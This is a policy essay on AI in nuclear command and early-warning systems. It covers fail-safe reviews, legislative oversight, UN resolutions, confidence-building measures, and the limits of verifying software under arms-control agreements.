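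*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the committee recommended more than 50 steps. The clearest result is the coded locks that the Navy finished putting on its submarine missiles in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but little public information exists on what became of that idea. Much of the report is still classified, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the recommendations the Pentagon carried out. Even the locks took four or five years, long enough for several generations of AI models.

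In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress cited new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare and ordered a second review, to cover weapons, command systems and attack warning. NTI, which had worked with Congress to get the review, states that it finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer wrote a year later that it finished shortly before Trump took office in January 2025, and assumed that there had been no briefing yet. NTI is more likely to be right because it was closer to the process. By October 2025, the Trump administration had not said publicly what it would do with the findings. It is also not public whether the reviewers examined machine learning.

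On 17 September 2026 Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. Williams argues that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviewers could make: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand AI.

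A review could bring the two groups together and trace how AI in conventional intelligence reaches nuclear advisers, which no single programme manager has a reason to do. The review would still be advisory, but the law ordering it could give it some force by requiring the defence secretary to accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. The law could also bar the department, until the secretary replied, from fielding any AI tool that the reviewers had judged unsafe.

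Each government can carry out a review alone, without a treaty or inspectors. NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. France already has a legal system of government control over its deterrent, which separates those responsible for security from those who carry out orders, although French officials avoid the term "fail-safe". Britain has a secretive group that appears to audit the vulnerability of its nuclear systems. Berghofer found that nuclear safety and security had come up in Parliament only once in recent years, when Lord Browne asked whether Britain planned a review like the American one. Both countries could build on these arrangements, but neither has announced an AI-informed review. In Russia, China and North Korea, a review could still find faults, but outsiders would have little reason to believe that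 it was independent.

### What legislatures can demand

Congress already receives some of the information it needs. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* requires the responsible officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear command system every even-numbered year. An AI annex to the annual briefing on nuclear employment would be more current, but Congress would also need prompt notice whenever a new model entered the warning chain.

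Withholding money is more forceful. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Congress used the fiscal 2022 defence act to limit the Pentagon's travel funds until the department began independent studies required two years earlier. Congress can therefore enforce a reporting duty, though the duty may go unmet for years first. A version of the same bill would have barred spending on removing a submarine warhead from service unless officials first certified that Russia and China had no equivalent. Lawmakers could similarly refuse to fund the use of a machine-learning model in attack warning until a named official had certified its test results and an auditor had seen the data. An official under pressure might sign anyway, but would be personally answerable for the certificate.

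Auditors can find faults but may be unable to correct them. GAO documented the weaknesses of NORAD's computers in 1981 and was still reporting on false events several years later. Section 1638 gives auditors little to enforce because it is a statement of policy.

### Cost, delay and independence

Good oversight needs many skilled people. In the five years before his testimony, Sullivan's command hired more than 1,000 engineers, but departures cut the net gain to about 300, and he still worried about having enough to oversee submarine work. The Pentagon's testing office has lost about half its civilian posts since May 2025, so new certification rules could just create a backlog. More staff would cost little compared with the $1.7 trillion that the Federation of American Scientists gives for 30 years of nuclear modernisation. The harder problem may be finding specialists who can get security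 clearances and will accept less than an AI company would pay.

A more serious objection is that a long certification could delay getting better software to the crews. SUBSAFE limits this problem by covering only the parts that prevent or control flooding, and a nuclear version could likewise leave routine uses of AI to ordinary rules.

Reviewers cannot check secret systems without access to them, and the organisation under review usually controls that access. Berghofer calls the American reviewers "semi-independent". Experts from AI companies have a different conflict of interest, because their employers may want to sell the software. Reviewers may also come to depend on AI for their own work. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that people who routinely see a system's output before forming a judgement may take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.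 Reviewers should read the test data before consulting the AI.

Internal reviewers can be a better choice than outsiders. SUBSAFE's safety office is part of the Navy, and it has worked well because its staff can stop a submarine from sailing and do not report to the manager whose schedule they delay. Kirkpatrick's committee was more independent of the Pentagon, but the Pentagon decided which of its recommendations to adopt. For AI in nuclear warning, insiders with a veto would probably prevent more mistakes than outsiders who can only advise, and a periodic outside review could check whether the insiders ever used their veto.

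## What can agreements between nuclear-armed states do?

A safety office with a veto can keep faulty software out of its own country's warning centres, but not out of a rival's. An American president could follow every rule proposed so far and still lose a city because a Russian or Chinese model mistook a pipeline fire for a missile launch. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, told a New York forum in November 2026 that governments must now keep track of how complex software behaves as well as interpret each other's intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

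Agreements could make a rival's software safer. They could also make a government more confident that the rival is testing properly. That confidence matters if each side will test only when it expects the other to, as in one version of the two-state game. So far the nuclear-armed states have agreed on a few sentences about human control, but not on a procedure for carrying them out.

### Joint statements and votes

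In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that they would keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That wording spread through the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States and Pakistan but not China or Russia, endorsed a voluntary Blueprint for Action with very similar wording. The third summit was in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) credits the summits with important work but argues that they lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear operations.

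The promise Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made on 16 November 2024 is the most notable because they led rival powers. They agreed that "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" should continue, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. They set up no talks on what either commitment required, and Biden left office two months later.

Mexico then took the subject to the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that would "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks those states to inform other governments voluntarily about the measures, and calls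 for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The resolution is not legally binding.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that Argentina and Burundi had also opposed the draft in committee.

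Britain and France voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that quotes their own pledge. With the United States, they said it did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. They may also have disliked its scope. In 2022 they had promised human involvement in "critical" actions, but the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems as a whole. A strict reader could apply that demand to software that routes messages.

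Russia called a debate at the United Nations premature until the nuclear powers had discussed the subject among themselves. China gave reasons similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers. Pakistan, by contrast, wanted the resolution to cover risks beyond command systems. It also thought the drafters had overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and how much they disclose about them.

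Some governments friendlier to the draft also had doubts. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate said Switzerland had voted for the draft but wanted more on how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war and on what the follow-up would involve. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear powers had rejected the result anyway.

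The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. No vote on a follow-up resolution appears to have been widely reported by early December.

### The conferences of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) attributes this to disagreement over Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran, so AI was not the cause. But an agreed document might not have helped much. The Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The last draft only called on the five recognised nuclear powers to hold a "constructive dialogue". Kimball reports that those five had insisted on removing any commitment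 to begin disarmament negotiations.

The Rome Declaration came out of a meeting of Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI company staff at the Vatican's summer estate on 14–16 July. Its signatories called on governments, AI developers and researchers "to act now". The declaration does not bind any government, but it brought together people from AI companies and nuclear policy, who seldom work on the same problems.

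At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states stayed away, the Associated Press reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

Official talks have hardly begun. The American delegation said at the May conference that the United States had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball found the offer vague and warned that five countries with very different forces could talk for a long time without achieving anything. In September he wrote for the Arms Control Association that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear matters since New START expired. He wanted Donald Trump and Xi to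 open talks on AI in nuclear systems at a Washington summit planned for that month, but it is unclear whether they discussed the idea.

Unofficial contacts continue. The Arms Control Association reports that its chair, the former American diplomat Thomas Countryman, spoke about the security of nuclear materials in Beijing in July, at an annual dialogue organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association. The same participants could also discuss false alarms without committing their governments.

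### From a pledge to a treaty

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to promise, ideally in a binding agreement, that a person will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He would add technical barriers, such as keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a war.

A treaty would be harder to abandon quietly than the present pledges, because a government would normally have to give notice before leaving and the others could ask why. The launch ban would require few nuclear-armed states to change anything, since most already say that a person will decide whether to launch. North Korea, however, would probably have to repeal its law on automatic retaliation. The ban on AI in targeting would be much harder to negotiate, because American officials want AI for planning and some want to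 use it to update strike options.

Recent talks on autonomous weapons are not encouraging. In November 2026 governments agreed to keep working on rules for them, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether the rules would be binding. Governments may be more likely to agree to a ban on computers launching nuclear weapons, because it is narrower than rules for every autonomous weapon.

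Negotiators would also need to agree on what they were regulating. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to software and applications in the technical command-and-control systems. The American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from awareness of an attack to managing the forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about "AI in NC3" but understand it to cover different systems.

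Diplomats could work through cases instead of defining "meaningful human control" in the abstract. In the invented pipeline fire, each delegation would say which steps needed a person, what that person had to see and whether that person could stop the process. The delegations would probably agree about the launch order and disagree about the software that discards heat readings. A list of the steps they agreed on would be more useful than replacing "meaningful" with another adjective.

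### Sharing failures and giving notice

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that it may be too early for full arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures.

A good first step would be for nuclear-armed states to tell each other about failures. After the false alarm of June 1980, NORAD stopped testing its communication lines with messages that had the same format as an attack warning. American officials could have shared that lesson without revealing any code, and a safer Soviet system would have made Americans safer too. Today, a government might warn others that a certain kind of model becomes overconfident when one sensor fails. Governments could also compare how they test new models, including how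 long a model must run alongside the old system before officers see its output.

Explaining how a model fails can also show others how to fool it. Governments would therefore have to limit the exchange to faults they had already fixed, or describe faults only in general terms. Podvig's warning about repairing Russia's radar network also applies here. An exchange could do harm if it increases officers' trust in their software more than it improves the software.

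Notification of major changes has a precedent in missile testing. Since 1988 an agreement has required the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. A similar agreement for software could require notice when a state first uses machine learning in attack warning, replaces a model, or plans a large test near live equipment. If Chinese forces then behaved strangely on the night of an announced upgrade, American officers would have an innocent explanation to consider.

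However, a rival could learn from a notice when a system is new and crews are least used to it. Governments might prefer to give notice some weeks after the change, which would still help explain later oddities. Officials would also have to make sure notices reached the right people. Norway had told Russia in advance about the scientific rocket that alarmed its radar operators in 1995, but the message never reached them.

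### Talking during an alarm

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. They could extend this duty to serious software faults. A direct line between warning centres would let duty officers ask about an alarm before presidents became involved.

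In the pipeline case, an American officer would ask what was burning, and a Russian officer would answer within minutes that it was a pipeline. The Americans could then check that specific claim against the unfiltered images, where an hour-old fire looks different from a missile launch. The call alone could not rule out an attack, because an attacker would give the same answer. Both sides would also need a way to authenticate messages, since software can now imitate a voice.

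A hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence chiefs. Regular test calls at a low level would make refusal less likely, though they would not remove the political reasons for it.

### Leaving each other's command systems alone

Governments could also promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, whether with missiles or by hacking. For systems that use AI, the promise should also rule out corrupting training data and sensor feeds. A country that suspects tampering with its warning model may stop believing the model when it correctly reports no attack, as well as when it gives a false alarm.

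India and Pakistan made a related agreement in 1988. They promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of these facilities every January. The agreement covers reactors and plants that handle nuclear material but not command posts, which governments would be reluctant to list. The Arms Control Association claims that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. India has denied striking one suspected storage site, and the dispute shows that there is much room to argue about what counts as a violation.

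Militaries would resist a broad ban on interfering with nuclear command systems, because those that also serve conventional forces are attractive targets in a conventional war. Such a ban would also be hard to apply to hacking, since a spy who has broken into a network to read messages can look much like a saboteur preparing to alter them, and no large power is likely to give up spying. The United States, Russia and China would have a better chance of agreeing not to interfere with a few systems whose main purpose is nuclear, such as missile-warning satellites and the links that carry launch orders.

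### Regular reports

Official descriptions of AI in nuclear command are too vague to be reassuring. In March 2026 Admiral Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped interpret large streams of data. A foreign analyst can't tell from this whether STRATCOM uses a model to sort maintenance records or to assess incoming missiles.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts, which would discuss the dangers and consider further limits. A useful report might cover whether machine learning filters warning data, whether officers can see the unfiltered data, and how long the newest model ran alongside the one it replaced. None of this would reveal a weakness that an enemy could exploit directly.

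Independent auditors could check each report, but no nuclear power would let foreign auditors move freely through its warning centres. The auditors would therefore be the country's own citizens with security clearances, and other governments would have to decide how far to trust them. An American auditor who reported to Congress and could publish a dissent would be fairly credible abroad, but an auditor employed by the ministry under audit would add very little.

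### What could inspectors confirm?

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could measure weapons. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads. Missiles are also large, and a country needs factories and launchers to replace them.

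An operator can copy software in minutes, and two computers running different programs can look identical from the outside. Engineers could replace a model within hours of inspectors approving it. Each approved model could have a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. The host could register the fingerprint without handing over the model, since nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.

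On a later visit, inspectors could watch the host recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matched, though they would still have to trust the computer that did the calculation. A match would show that the host had kept a copy of the approved model, but not that officers had used that copy the previous night or that no other system fed the same display. Permanent monitoring equipment could check more often, but the host would fear that the equipment leaked secrets or could disable the system, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it.

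Access to the model itself would not settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network cannot yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Inspectors could run tests, but like the system's developers, they would have too few real attacks to test it on. Access would also endanger the host, because a rival with a copy of the model could privately try millions of decoys on it until one worked.

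| Promise | What inspectors could confirm | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No computer can launch by itself | At a site they visit, whether a visible link connects warning software to launch equipment | Hidden links, undeclared sites, changes after the visit |
| An officer checks every warning against original data | That the post and the data feed exist, and how officers perform in a drill | Whether officers check anything on an ordinary night |
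| Only tested models enter service | That a stored file matches the registered fingerprint | Which model is actually running, and how it handles unfamiliar data |
| AI does not choose nuclear targets | Very little | A planner consulting a language model on another computer |
| Silo missiles cannot launch within minutes | Whether the safety switches are in the safe position | Crews returning after the inspection, unless somebody monitors the silos |

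The last promise is the easiest to check, although it is not about AI. Satellite images could show crews at the silos, but not an engineer replacing a software file. Governments that want a verifiable agreement about the dangers of AI might therefore make more progress by negotiating how quickly missiles can launch. Physically separating warning software from launch equipment is probably the next best subject for such an agreement, because inspectors would at least have cables and switches to examine.

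### Is an unverifiable promise worth anything?

Herbert Lin is probably right to doubt agreements that depend on inspecting software, but governments have sometimes kept promises that nobody could check.

In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises about a week later, and both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without an inspection system. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Nobody could verify the data in the missiles' guidance systems, and crews could change it back within minutes, so the agreement did little to make either country safer.

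The 1991 promises achieved more partly because both governments wanted fewer of these weapons in the field, particularly as the Soviet Union was falling apart. Promises to test warning software are similar, because a government that tests its own model properly benefits even if its rival cheats: its model is less likely to cause a war by mistake. A promise not to use AI to hunt mobile missiles is much less likely to last without verification, since a government that cheated would gain a military advantage.

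An unverifiable promise can also change what a rival believes. In the version of the two-state game where each side prefers to test only if the other does, a government should test if it thinks the chance that its rival is testing is above two-thirds. Suppose it starts at 60 percent, so it plans to field early. It also thinks that 90 percent of governments that test would sign a pledge, compared with 60 percent of governments that do not. If the rival signs, the probability that it is testing becomes

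(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69,

which is just enough to make testing the better choice. These figures are illustrative. If careless governments would sign as readily as careful ones, the probability stays at 60 percent and the pledge changes nothing.

Other states learn more from a pledge that a careless government would find awkward to make. Publishing the test standard, naming the responsible officer and passing a law all help, because auditors, legislators and unhappy engineers can then compare what the government promised with what it does. These measures help less in Russia, China and North Korea, where such people can rarely speak in public, so American planners would learn less from a Chinese pledge than Chinese planners would from an American one.

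The pledge would also affect the government that signed it. A Pentagon official asked to approve an untested warning model could refuse by citing an international commitment.

### The sceptics' case

Russia's objection to undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" has merit, even if it is also a delaying tactic. If a treaty left "control" undefined, Washington could accuse Moscow of violating it through a practice that Moscow had always considered legal, and the dispute could increase mistrust.

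But undefined terms are a reason to negotiate definitions, and Russia could help write them. Russia argues that the nuclear powers should talk first, but its argument is weaker because they are not talking. In the meantime, Russia could accept a commitment that does not depend on the disputed terms, such as keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch equipment.

The American objection has broadened. In 2024 the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution mainly arranged for governments to exchange views, and the United Nations recorded a final vote of 167 to 5, so few other governments saw it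 as a step towards central control. The objection doesn't apply to a bilateral arrangement with Beijing or Moscow, which would create no global body and could stay secret.

Britain, France and the United States have a fairer complaint, which is that the nuclear resolution overlooks AI's potential benefits, such as more reliable warning. Mexico could test how much this objection matters by adding a paragraph on those benefits, as Switzerland suggested. If the three countries still voted against the text, their real objection would probably be to outside scrutiny.

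The speed of AI development is a harder problem for supporters of agreements. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who noted that private companies lead this development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. A treaty requiring an officer to see the original data would still be current when it was ratified, unlike one that named particular AI models.

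Rivalry is even harder to overcome. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. Two years after Biden and Xi made their promise, there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing have agreed what it requires of an officer in a warning centre. As a smaller first step, each side could describe one old false alarm and explain how its engineers fixed the cause, which would need no treaty and little trust.
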